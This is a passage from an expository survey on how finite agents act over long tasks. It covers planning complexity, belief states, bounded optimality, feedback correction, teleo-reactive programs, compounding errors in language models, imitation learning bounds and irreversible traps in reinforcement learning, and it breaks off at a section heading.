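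Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a planning problem. The agent can set each of n switches on or off, but only once. There are also up to 8n³ lamps, some already lit, and its goal is to light them all. The agent can light a lamp if at least one of three listed switches is in the position listed for that lamp. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions, which is 64,040 for 20 switches. A small, fast plan that always reached the goal would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. These puzzles are versions of the problem 3SAT, and a quick solution to 3SAT would give quick solutions to a huge range of problems that researchers believe are hard.

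The theorem rules out small, fast plans for all planning problems at once, but it is compatible with Blockhead, because a particular task can have a short rule. The difficulty of the switches also depends on the agent being unable to reset them. One wrong setting can leave a lamp dark for good, so the agent has to work out the settings before it touches any switch.

### What an agent can safely forget

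Chapman's appeal to memory leaves open what the agent should remember. A builder who doesn't yet know the best actions can't check directly whether two histories will continue to have the same ones. The builder can instead use a stricter test that doesn't require knowing them, which lets two histories share a state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, whatever the agent does. Merging them loses nothing as long as the goal concerns what happens from now on.

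A description of the surroundings that is complete in this sense has the Markov property, which Boutilier and colleagues define as follows. If x_t is the state of the surroundings at step t, then

P(x_{t+1} | x_t, x_{t−1}, …, x_0) = P(x_{t+1} | x_t).

If an agent knows the present state, also knowing the past doesn't help it predict the next one. Often, though, the agent can't see the present state. Hasinoff imagines a cleaning robot that confuses a corner of one office with a similar corner in another office down the hall. Such an agent can instead keep a belief state, which lists the probability of each possible state of its surroundings. The belief state completely summarises what the agent believed at the start and everything it has experienced since.

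The robot on its way to the charging dock can use a very simple belief state. Its 20-pace route goes through a door that is open nine days in ten, and the way round is 28 paces. An additional sensor detects a draught through the doorway and reads "open" or "shut" once a second. It is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The robot takes ten readings before it sets off, which gives 1,024 possible histories.

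Before the first reading, the odds that the door is open are 9 to 1. An "open" reading is four times as likely when the door is open as when it is shut, so it multiplies the odds by four, and a "shut" reading divides them by four. After a "open" readings and s "shut" ones, the odds are

9 × 4^(a − s).

The order of the readings doesn't matter, so the robot needs to keep only the difference a − s. This reduces 1,024 histories to 11 cases without losing any information the robot needs.

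With five "open" readings and five "shut", the odds that the door is open are still 9 to 1, so the robot should head for the door. With four "open" and six "shut", the odds fall to 9 to 16, a 36% chance that the door is open. Trying the door would then take an average of 0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 40 = 32.8 paces, so the robot should take the way round. The door is the better choice in 638 of the histories, and the way round is better in the other 386.

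Even with only two choices, the robot has to remember the count while readings are still arriving, because its current preference alone doesn't determine how it should respond to the next reading. After nine readings, the door is the better choice whether "open" leads five to four or trails four to five. If the tenth reading is "shut", the door remains the better choice in the first case but not in the second.

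To calculate a belief state, the agent must know how its sensors err and what its actions do. If the draught sensor is really right only 60% of the time, the robot will be much too confident. The exact belief may also not fit in finite memory, because a − s could grow without limit if the readings went on forever. A finite robot has to stop counting somewhere, but at a difference of ten the odds are already more than nine million to one, so stopping there loses very little accuracy.

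The robot can't shorten the history of lamp flashes this way, because each sequence gives it a different belief about the forks ahead. A perfect summary is therefore as long as the history itself.

### Thinking at the moment of action

Ginsberg's own solution was for the agent to observe its situation and think before acting. He did not object to rough stored plans for walking or video games, where speed matters most. For other tasks, he wanted an agent that could improve its choice by thinking longer. It could plan in advance for likely situations, but it would have to plan again when something unexpected happened, or remain limited by what its designers had foreseen.

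Thinking helps because the agent only needs an answer for the history it has, but thinking also depends on regularities. With five possible actions at each step, the robot has 5^28, or about 4 × 10^19, ways to act over 28 steps. If it has a map of a floor 40 squares long and 40 wide, it doesn't need to try them all, because every route to the same square leaves it with the same remaining problem. The search has to consider at most 1,600 squares.

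An agent that makes a new plan after every step can still go in circles. In an example equivalent to one from Jonsson and Backstrom, an agent has to open a door, which it can do at any time, whether a light is on or off. Its planning program always returns a plan to flip the light switch and then open the door. The plan would work if the agent finished it, but the agent carries out only the first action before making a new plan, so it switches the light on and off forever. This couldn't happen if the program always found a shortest plan, because each step would leave one fewer to take.

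Chapman argued more generally that planning programs also faced an explosion of possibilities, because they spent most of their time working out the details of possible worlds. He thought that combining such a planner with a fast reactive system would keep the worst of both, because the planner needed too much computation and the reactive system did not look far enough ahead. He accepted that many tasks need plans, but wanted researchers to study how people use them. People fill in a plan's gaps with common sense, so a plan can be much simpler than the activity it describes.

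Planning gets much harder when the agent can't see the state of its surroundings, because it must plan a response to each thing it might sense. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 2^(2^T − 1) different plans for T steps. That is 128 plans for three steps and about 9 × 10^307 for ten. Some methods are better than trying every plan, but Hasinoff notes that in the worst case the work of finding an exact solution still grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. In 2003 the best exact methods could handle at most a few dozen states.

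Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observation for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, so nobody expects a fast general method. Madani, Hanks and Condon later proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, no program can always determine whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. This question is undecidable, so extra computing time does not help. If rewards count for less the later they come, however, a program can get as close to the best plan as anyone likes, though it may take far too long.

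### What thinking cannot supply

Even unlimited thought can't give an agent information it hasn't received through its senses. Two buildings could each have a fork with a north and a south branch, both five paces long, and be identical except that the dock is at the end of the north branch in one and the south branch in the other. When the robot reaches the fork, its history is the same in both buildings, so any policy gives the same action in both. If that action is "north", it is right in one building and wrong in the other.

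Choosing at random doesn't avoid this. If the robot goes north with probability q, it makes the wrong choice with probability 1 − q in one building and q in the other, and one of these is always at least a half. More memory or a faster processor wouldn't help, because the history contains nothing to remember or reason from.

If the two buildings are equally likely, both branches are equally good on the evidence, and the robot has perfect action knowledge whichever it takes. But not knowing which building it is in makes its route longer on average. Half the time it reaches the dock in five paces, and half the time it walks five paces down the wrong branch, five back and five more to the dock, so the average is 10. A robot that knew the building would always need five. Only another observation could reduce the difference, and here the robot gets one by walking down a branch. If the wrong branch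 ended in an open stairwell, finding out this way would stop the robot from reaching the dock.

### The best program for the machine

If an agent can't always work out the best action in time, its designer needs another standard of success. One proposal is for the agent to choose the best amount and kind of thinking for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that this choice also takes time and can be harder than the original decision. They instead use bounded optimality, which requires only that the agent's program be the best one its machine can run.

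They separate an agent's policy from the program that produces it. A perfectly rational agent has the best policy of all, but a given machine M can run only certain programs, and these produce only the feasible policies. Feasible is stricter than computable, because the program has to deliver each action on time. Let V(l, M, E) be the average value that program l achieves on machine M in E, the set of environments that its designer expects. The bounded-optimal program is then

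l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Such a program always exists, but it can be hard to find. Eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they have not found the best one for chess.

They could identify the best program in simpler cases. One example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading an address, and the slower ones are more reliable. If it always has the same amount of time, the best program runs the most reliable procedure that finishes in time. If each second of thought lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the total loss.

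When the deadline is uncertain, it can be worthwhile to run several procedures in turn, so that the machine has an answer ready if the next letter arrives early. In the paper's example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Three procedures take two, five and seven seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When the deadline comes, the machine uses the best answer it has.

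If it runs them in that order, it has the first answer after two seconds and the second after seven, and it never finishes the third. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between the second and seventh seconds and a 30% chance of falling later, so the average value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No other program made from these procedures does better. The five-second procedure by itself also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the most reliable one gives only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 because it usually finishes too late. A machine that produced the most reliable answer instantly would average 0.7. The bounded-optimal program averages just over a third of that, even though it contains no mistake for its designer to fix.

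## The case that rough knowledge and correction are enough

Chapman and Schoppers wanted to make the table of right actions shorter. Another reply to Ginsberg is that an agent often doesn't need the right action. It only has to see roughly how far it is from its goal, do something that usually helps, and look again. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the results of each action affect the choice of the next. In open-loop control, the agent chooses its actions without looking at the results.

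### What looking again is worth

Suppose a robot has to walk 100 paces in a straight line across a hall. Each pace pushes it left or right at random by a typical distance s (the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error). If the robot never checks its position, its errors add up, though many cancel. The average squares of independent errors add, so after n paces the robot is typically s√n from its line, or 10s after 100 paces.

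A closed-loop robot looks after every pace and removes half the error it sees. If e_t is its distance from the line after pace t, and w_t is the new error from that pace, then

e_t = ½e_{t−1} + w_t.

Halving an error quarters its square, so the average squared error V settles where V = V/4 + s². This gives V = 4s²/3, so the robot is typically about 1.15s from its line, however far it walks.

Looking helps even more against a constant bias. If something pulls the robot left by b at every pace, the errors never cancel, and the open-loop robot is 100b off after 100 paces. The closed-loop robot removes half of its error at each pace, so its drift levels off at 2b, where the half it removes equals the b that each pace adds.

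| Paces | Random error, open loop | Random error, closed loop | Constant bias, open loop | Constant bias, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s | b | b |
| 10 | 3.2s | 1.15s | 10b | 2b |
| 100 | 10s | 1.15s | 100b | 2b |
| 10,000 | 100s | 1.15s | 10,000b | 2b |

If s is five centimetres and b is two centimetres, the open-loop robot ends its 100 paces about two metres to the left, give or take half a metre. The closed-loop robot ends four centimetres to the left, give or take six centimetres.

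The same arithmetic applies to dead reckoning, in which a robot estimates its position from its own movements. *Agents Modeling the World*, a section from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, lists slipping wheels and wheels of slightly the wrong diameter as sources of error. Slipping causes roughly random errors, while a wrong diameter causes a bias. The textbook warns that such estimates soon become useless and recommends combining prediction with sensing. It adds that an imperfect model is still useful, since a route on a map helps a robot even if it doesn't specify every movement.

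The robot's sight can be rough too. Suppose each look is wrong by about 10s, as much as the open-loop robot strays in 100 paces. If the robot removes half of the apparent error, its typical distance from the line is about 5.9s. If it removes only a tenth, that distance falls to about 3.2s, because the mistakes in many looks partly cancel. However, the drift caused by a constant bias then settles at 10b instead of 2b.

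### Teleo-reactive programs

Nils Nilsson, who had written the universal plan for spelling "fruitcake", later built feedback into a way of programming robots. He points out in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994) that in an ordinary program, a routine that calls another has to wait for it to finish. If something unexpected happens in the meantime, the calling routine can step in only where the programmer has provided an interrupt.

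A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of conditions, each with an action. The robot continually checks the list from the top and carries out the action for the first condition that holds, switching as soon as a different condition becomes the first to hold. The top condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. The programmer works backwards from there, so that each action normally brings about a condition higher in the list. Nilsson calls this the regression property. A list with this property, in which at least one condition always holds, will reach its goal if the robot senses and acts without error.

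Nilsson's program for going to a location has three lines. If the robot is there, it does nothing; if it is facing the location, it moves forward; otherwise it turns. The robot looking for its charging dock can step in any of four directions without turning, so its version is slightly different:

1. At the dock: do nothing.
2. In the dock's row: step east or west towards the dock.
3. Anywhere else: step north or south towards the dock's row.

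Suppose the robot knows which square it is on, and the dock is 12 squares east and eight north. The robot takes eight steps north to reach the dock's row, then starts east. After seven steps east, a cleaner shoves it three squares south and one square east. The robot is no longer in the dock's row, so it takes three steps north and then four east. It reaches the dock after taking 22 steps, two more than it would have needed without the shove.

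A robot that had stored the original 20 moves and carried them out without looking would finish four squares from the dock. The teleo-reactive robot has no instruction about cleaners and no record that anyone pushed it. It would also have benefited if the cleaner had put it down next to the dock, since it would then have taken one more step and stopped.

These three lines cover every square of an open floor and every position of the dock. Nilsson handles obstacles with another program, "amble", which heads straight for the location if the way is clear. If it isn't, the program picks a point to one side of the obstacle and ambles there first. This route may not be the shortest, but the robot keeps checking the conditions of both programs, so it abandons the detour at once if somebody moves the obstacle.

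Nilsson also suggested that if a list has gaps and none of its conditions holds, a planning program can extend the list by working further back from the goal until it reaches a condition that does hold. This is one answer to Ginsberg's worry about gaps in caches.

According to Nilsson, occasional setbacks only delay the robot as long as its actions "usually" have their normal effects. He deliberately leaves "usually" undefined but notes that a probabilistic analysis is possible. The argument depends on that word, and making it precise requires a theorem about drift, the expected progress in one step.

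His experiments were preliminary, and he gives no success rates. Simulated robots built structures from bars while other robots changed the surroundings. A real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors followed walls and corridors. It kept going despite occasional extreme errors in its range readings, people sharing the hallway and deliberate attempts to confuse it.

Nilsson also found that the programs were hard to debug because they often worked rather well despite mistakes. A mistake might do no harm until another program relied on the faulty one. So correction can repair errors but also hide them from the programmer.

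### What correction needs

An agent can correct only the errors that show up in its observations. Delgrande and Levesque, in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (2012), imagine an agent with three switches, all off. It means to flip the centre switch, but the light is bad and it flips the left one. It now believes that the centre switch is on and the left one is off, and both beliefs are false. If it kept making such mistakes without looking, its beliefs would become less and less accurate.

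If the agent then senses that the left switch is on, it can work out that it flipped the wrong switch and that the centre one is therefore still off, so one observation corrects both beliefs. It can do this because it has kept track of less plausible possibilities, including that it flipped the wrong switch. But it trusts its newest information most, so a false report would mislead it.

Looking more often doesn't help if the sensor is always wrong in the same way. If the walking robot's sensor always places it one pace too far left, it will settle one pace to the right of its line and detect no error.

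Broda and Hogger (2006), in *Designing Effective Policies for Minimal Agents*, object that Nilsson's method assumes the agent can observe the state of its surroundings and, above all, tell when it has reached the goal. They study very simple agents, for uses such as nanomedicine, that may not be able to do this. Their policies contain no test for the goal. The designer compares policies in a model of the surroundings and picks the one most likely to lead to the goal with reasonable effort. This shifts part of the work from the agent to its designer, who may have to compare many thousands of policies even for a task with four blocks and three actions.

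The agent also needs an action that makes things better, though it need not be the best one. A water bath with a heater and no cooler can detect that sunlight has made it too warm, but it can only wait for the water to cool. An action in the right direction can also be too large. If the walking robot always moves three times as far as it should to correct an error, an error of one pace to the left becomes two to the right, then four to the left, then eight to the right. Some errors also lead into traps, where correction no longer works.

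Even an agent with a good signal and useful actions can fail if it doesn't remember what it has tried. A fly heading for the light keeps hitting the closed half of a window while the other half is open. A robot without memory can do the same. Suppose a glass screen stands between it and the dock, and its rule is to step towards the light unless the bumper on that side is on, in which case it steps back. It steps east, touches the glass, steps back and steps east again until its battery runs out.

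A two-bit counter would be enough to free the robot. After the third bump, it could follow the glass northwards until the bumper went off, then reset the counter and head for the light. A memoryless robot that stepped sideways instead of back would also get round a flat screen, but could still get stuck in a corner. If nothing around it changes, a robot with no memory or randomness that returns to a square will repeat the same loop forever.

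Memory also lets an agent act on facts it can't currently sense, as Broda and Hogger illustrate with blocks. Nilsson's robot can keep removing the blocks on top of block A as long as it knows that A is covered, even when it is looking elsewhere. An agent that acts only on its current readings loses that information as soon as it turns away to put a block down. In Nilsson's experiments, the robots tested their conditions on a model they had built from past and present readings.

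Finally, correction has to be fast enough. Nilsson recommends his programs only where events happen slowly compared with the robot's calculations. If the walking robot looks only once every ten paces and then removes half its error, its typical random error just before each look is about 3.7s instead of 1.15s, and the error from its constant bias settles at 20b.

Late information can be worse than infrequent information. Suppose the robot corrects after every pace, but its readings are three paces old. It starts one pace to the left of its line, and each correction removes half the error it had three paces ago. By the time the readings show that it has reached the line, the robot is well past it. Even with no new errors, it swings to 1.25 paces on the right, then 1.5 on the left, then almost 1.8 on the right. Removing half the error works well with fresh readings, but with readings this old,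 each swing is wider than the last.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, identified a limit on correction. In the 1950s he described regulation as a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome.

Suppose somebody pushes the robot up to five squares north of its line, and the robot can then move back zero, two or four squares. The table shows how far north of its line it ends up, with its best response to each push in bold.

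| Push north | Move back 0 | Move back 2 | Move back 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | **0** | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | **0** |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

The robot can always get within one square of its line, but it can't always get back to the line itself. No column contains the same number twice, so a given outcome can appear at most three times in the whole table, once for each response. Six pushes must therefore leave at least 6/3 = 2 different outcomes. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If no column of the table repeats an outcome, then

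number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

The robot would need at least six responses to get the same outcome after every push, and they would have to be the right ones.

Ashby's law that perfect regulation needs a different response for each disturbance applies only when no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. This limits the support the law seems to give to the case against finite agents. Ashby left out the easier cases, in which one response can deal with several disturbances. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it from many kinds of blow without the tortoise having to tell them apart. Chapman similarly argued that an agent can treat most situations as one of a few kinds.

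Under the law, a regulator also needs fewer responses if it can accept a rough result. Three responses are enough to keep the robot within one square of its line. The table allows only one response to each push, but an agent that looks again can respond several times. Suppose the robot's only three responses are to step one square north, step one square south or stay where it is. In five steps it can undo any push of up to five squares in either direction, which makes 11 different disturbances, provided that nobody pushes it again in the meantime.

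Ashby's regulator detects a disturbance and responds before the disturbance has any effect, as a mouse does when it sees a cat coming and reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Many regulators can't do this. A thermostat, for example, can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask into its water bath, so it does nothing until the water starts to cool.

Ashby concluded that a regulator driven only by error cannot be perfect. Its information about disturbances comes from the errors it is trying to prevent, so the better it works, the less information it gets. If it held the temperature exactly constant, it would get none and could not respond to anything. The walking robot has the same limitation. It needs an error of 2b to cancel a bias of b at every pace, and if it ever got back to its line, the bias would push it off again. A robot that stored its past corrections could detect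 that they were always to the right and aim a little to the right in advance, but a new disturbance would still push it off its line before it could respond.

This often doesn't matter, because things go wrong by degrees. Ashby's example is an animal that gets thirsty long before it dies of thirst. If it drinks when it is halfway to dying, its regulation has been imperfect but it is still alive. Correction by error therefore suits goals for which a small error gives a warning and does little harm, but not those for which the first error is fatal.

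### Staying on target in a long task

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argues that correction is essential to long and difficult tasks, such as new, large-scale engineering projects. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The world is large, the agent can't see most of it, and events keep upsetting its plans. Soares thinks the way to succeed is probably to become good at removing obstacles of every kind and to keep turning back towards the same target. An agent that changed targets at each new obstacle would not reliably reach its original one.

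In an earlier comment, Soares argued against working everything out in advance, much as Ginsberg did. He gave the example of a biologist who would have to plan for every possible experimental result and interpret results that never occurred. His post adds that an agent's thinking has to keep returning to one target.

Soares calls his post vague and his claim almost tautological. He supports the claim mainly with the example of people, who keep finding new ways to get a good meal when the old ones fail. Much of the later discussion was about whether such persistence amounts to "wanting" something in a sense that makes AI dangerous.

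Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that agents built from language models already adjust to obstacles when someone asks them to achieve a goal. The person can change that goal by giving them a different instruction. He also questioned whether long tasks need anything special. Soares had given the example of writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and Christiano pointed out that a writer could decide what will happen, make a note of it, and include hints while writing. Another commenter suggested asking an AI system for the best next action every time something new happened.

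These replies show that the target needn't be part of the component that chooses the actions, though correction is still necessary. Suppose that at every square the robot sends its position and the dock's to a computer, which returns a direction and keeps no record of the exchange. The robot still recovers from every push, even though the computer keeps no goal between steps. Some part of the system must store the dock's position and continue to request directions, and here the robot does both. Soares's claim is therefore more convincing about the whole system than about any one part of it.

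Some evidence links adaptability to success at longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test, which draws on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and the correlations could arise simply because more capable models do better at both kinds of test.

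## The case that errors pile up or cannot be undone

The robot walking across the hall stays near its line because it sees each error and corrects half of it with its next step. In many other tasks, one unnoticed error may ruin the result, or an error may take the agent into a situation that it has never learned to handle or can't leave.

### One error in a hundred

Take a task of T steps that a single error ruins. If the agent errs at each step with probability e, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability

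(1 − e)^T.

With an error rate e of 1% per step, the agent completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps without error 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of at most about one in 9,500 steps.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this argument in 2023 against language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports the view that such models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates the argument with the same 1% and 37%, and points out that it describes actual models poorly. By 2025, models were writing several coherent pages at a time, and often revised an earlier reading of a problem as they went. A coherent page can still be wrong, but the prediction that long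 outputs must become incoherent has not come true.

The formula leaves out correction. If the agent catches and undoes 90% of its errors before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

| Steps | No errors undone | 90% undone | 99% undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
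| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

Undoing nine errors in ten lets the agent go ten times as far with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. To keep it steady, the agent has to let through a smaller share of errors on longer tasks. A few more checks per step can be enough, provided they miss different errors. If each check catches 90% of the errors that are left, one check per step gives 90% success over 100 steps, and five checks per step give the same over a million.

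The formula also treats every step as equally risky and every error as fatal. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that only some tokens are critical, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If only ten tokens in 100 could spoil an answer, the chance of success without any correction would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. The paper cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. This makes the proposal plausible, but it measures dependence and doesn't show that errors in the other 91% are harmless. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead counts any output within a set distance of the right one as a success. For a program, the distance could be the number of failed tests.

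Errors can also depend on each other in a way that hurts the agent. A language model's mistakes stay in the text it is continuing, where they can mislead it later. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this. If q is the error rate after a clean start and c is the effect of earlier errors, the error rate at step t is about

q_t = q(1 + c)^(t−1).

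With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the error rate reaches 7% by step 100, and the agent can expect about three errors in 100 steps instead of one. Its chance of making no errors is still 37%, because only an earlier error can raise the rate. The effect therefore matters most when one error isn't fatal and the agent has to recover. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not estimate c from real models.

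*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) claims that a model can't roll back an early error by itself, and proposes training that makes steps erasable. A model can't remove a wrong digit it has already written, but it can write that the digit was wrong and use the right one from then on, though it may not do so. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote the whole answer themselves, and did better when given the correct earlier digits. Other researchers had found signs inside such models that distinguish wrong text from right. The paper therefore suggests that a model may in some sense register its mistake and still continue the text in the same faulty way, in which case detecting the error doesn't help.

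*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) narrows LeCun's argument further. Accumulating errors show how a model can fail to carry out a plan, but they don't show that it failed to learn one. A model that has learned a good plan but often makes mistakes in following it might need only better checking, which would not help a model that never learned a plan.

### Mistakes where there are no examples

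An agent can learn to act by copying an expert. Our robot might learn to walk down the middle of a corridor by watching a guide do it a thousand times. The guide never brushes against the wall, so the robot has no example of what to do if it touches the wall. One bad step puts the robot in a situation it knows less about, which makes another bad step more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Let the learner choose a different action from the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets, and let each of the T steps cost at most one point. The learner's total cost is then at most

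expert's cost + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil every later step. With ε at 0.1%, the extra loss is at most 10 points over 100 steps and 40 over 200. If each mistake only lost the learner one point and had no later effects, the extra loss would be 0.1 and 0.2 points.

In the worst case, errors do grow with T². Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item and errs 1% of the time. When it works from its own previous output, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items. Repeating one bit 100 times with a 1% error rate gives the same figure. A slip turns a 1 into a 0, and the learner then copies the 0 until another slip turns it back.

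Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations of the task. Then it performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains on the full set and tries again. After enough rounds, its examples include the situations its own mistakes lead to. When the robot brushed the wall, the guide would show it how to get back to the middle.

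For a learner that errs in a share ε of the situations that it reaches itself, the limit is

expert's cost + uTε.

DAgger's guarantee has this form plus a small constant, where ε is the error of the best available policy on the situations collected in training.

The theory measures recoverability by u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only with T. On an open floor, a wrong step adds two steps to the robot's route, one away from the dock and one back, so u is 2. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps then adds at most two steps. If a wrong step can send the robot down a stairwell, u is as large as the rest of the task, and the limit grows with T² again.

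Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a kart in a video game and on playing Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier methods. However, it needs an expert available throughout training to judge situations that the expert would never have got into.

Later work suggests that plain imitation often doesn't need this help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze whole runs rather than single steps. Let p be the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first departure, the learner meets the same situations as the expert, so it loses nothing unless it departs. If it does, it loses at most R, the value of the whole task. Its expected loss is therefore at most R × p.

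If we know only that the learner errs in a share ε of the expert's situations, p could be as high as Tε. With one point at stake per step, R is T, and the loss is T × Tε = T²ε, as before. Foster and colleagues showed that a common training method can keep p much lower than that. The method penalises the learner by the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the probability that it gave to the expert's action. Builders of language models train them in the same way. For a learner choosing among N possible policies after n demonstrations, the loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

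8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

This expression depends on T only through R, which may grow with T. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 1%, the learner loses at most about 15% of the value of the task, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000. If each step has one point at stake, doubling the length of the task doubles the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss, rather than quadrupling it as in the older analysis.

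The result depends on three conditions. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If its choices are random, the number of demonstrations can still have to grow with T², although a condition like recoverability reduces this to T. The learner must also use much the same rule at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with T, and the old disadvantage returns. The expert's policy must also be among the N that the learner can represent. A finite learner can't be sure of this, since Ginsberg's argument shows that most policies are too large for it.

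Where the conditions hold, even an expert who comments on the learner's mistakes can't improve on this bound in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's loss, as a share of the task's value, did not grow with the length of the task. Text-generation tests gave roughly the same result, with more exceptions. Foster and colleagues still expect DAgger-style training to help in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture. So copying an expert doesn't always make errors multiply, but the theory doesn't rule that out for a learner that can't represent what the expert does.

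### Traps

The bounds for imitation limit the loss from a mistake, but in a trap the loss has no limit, because it continues forever. Learning theorists measure this loss as regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than the best policy would. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes this impossible, because once the agent enters it, regret grows in proportion to time.

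In her example, action A earns a point at every step, while action B earns nothing and moves the agent to a state where it can never earn points again. In a second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely try both actions, and any rule it follows does badly in at least one of the two environments.

Most learning theory assumes that traps don't exist. It usually does this by assuming ergodicity, which means that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that under this assumption the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The paper notes that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, though it fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't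 get itself back into the air.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists less obvious forms of the assumption that errors can be undone. Some theories return the agent to its starting point after every attempt. Others compare it with the best policy from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as a success because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy adds that standard algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulation that can be restarted.

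Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the problem extends beyond a few careless algorithms. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose prospects in any computable environment approach the best available from their current position. This standard is lenient because it ignores whatever the agent has lost along the way.

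Such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it stopped trying one in a situation that kept recurring. Some computable environment matches all its experience so far, but one more try there would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would be far from optimal in that environment, contradicting the assumption that it is optimal in every computable environment.

If one of those courses of action has a fixed chance, say one in 1,000, of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives n tries with probability 0.999^n, which is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. Because it never stops trying, it is certain to be destroyed eventually unless, from some time on, nothing it can do in any recognisable situation has a real chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world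 could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its other abilities.

The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a way to get nearly the highest reward forever. The three best-known agents of this kind explore the same way even if there is one. Almost the same result holds under a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent's average performance approach the best.

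An obvious reply is that nobody should want an asymptotically optimal agent. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Given the evidence, his best action was to stay on the ground, and an agent that acts on the evidence can stop exploring for the same reason.

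Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The first always gives half a point. The second has an even chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and a full point after that. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the one before. At the beginning, trying the second action once raises its average expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is down to one in 103. Another try would lower the agent's expected reward to 0.46 at most, so it never tries again, even though it may be missing a better reward.

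The theorem is therefore a reason to reject a goal that no finite agent needs. It doesn't show that an agent that aims only for good results must destroy itself, but such an agent still needs a way to tell which experiments are safe enough to try.

### Keeping a way back

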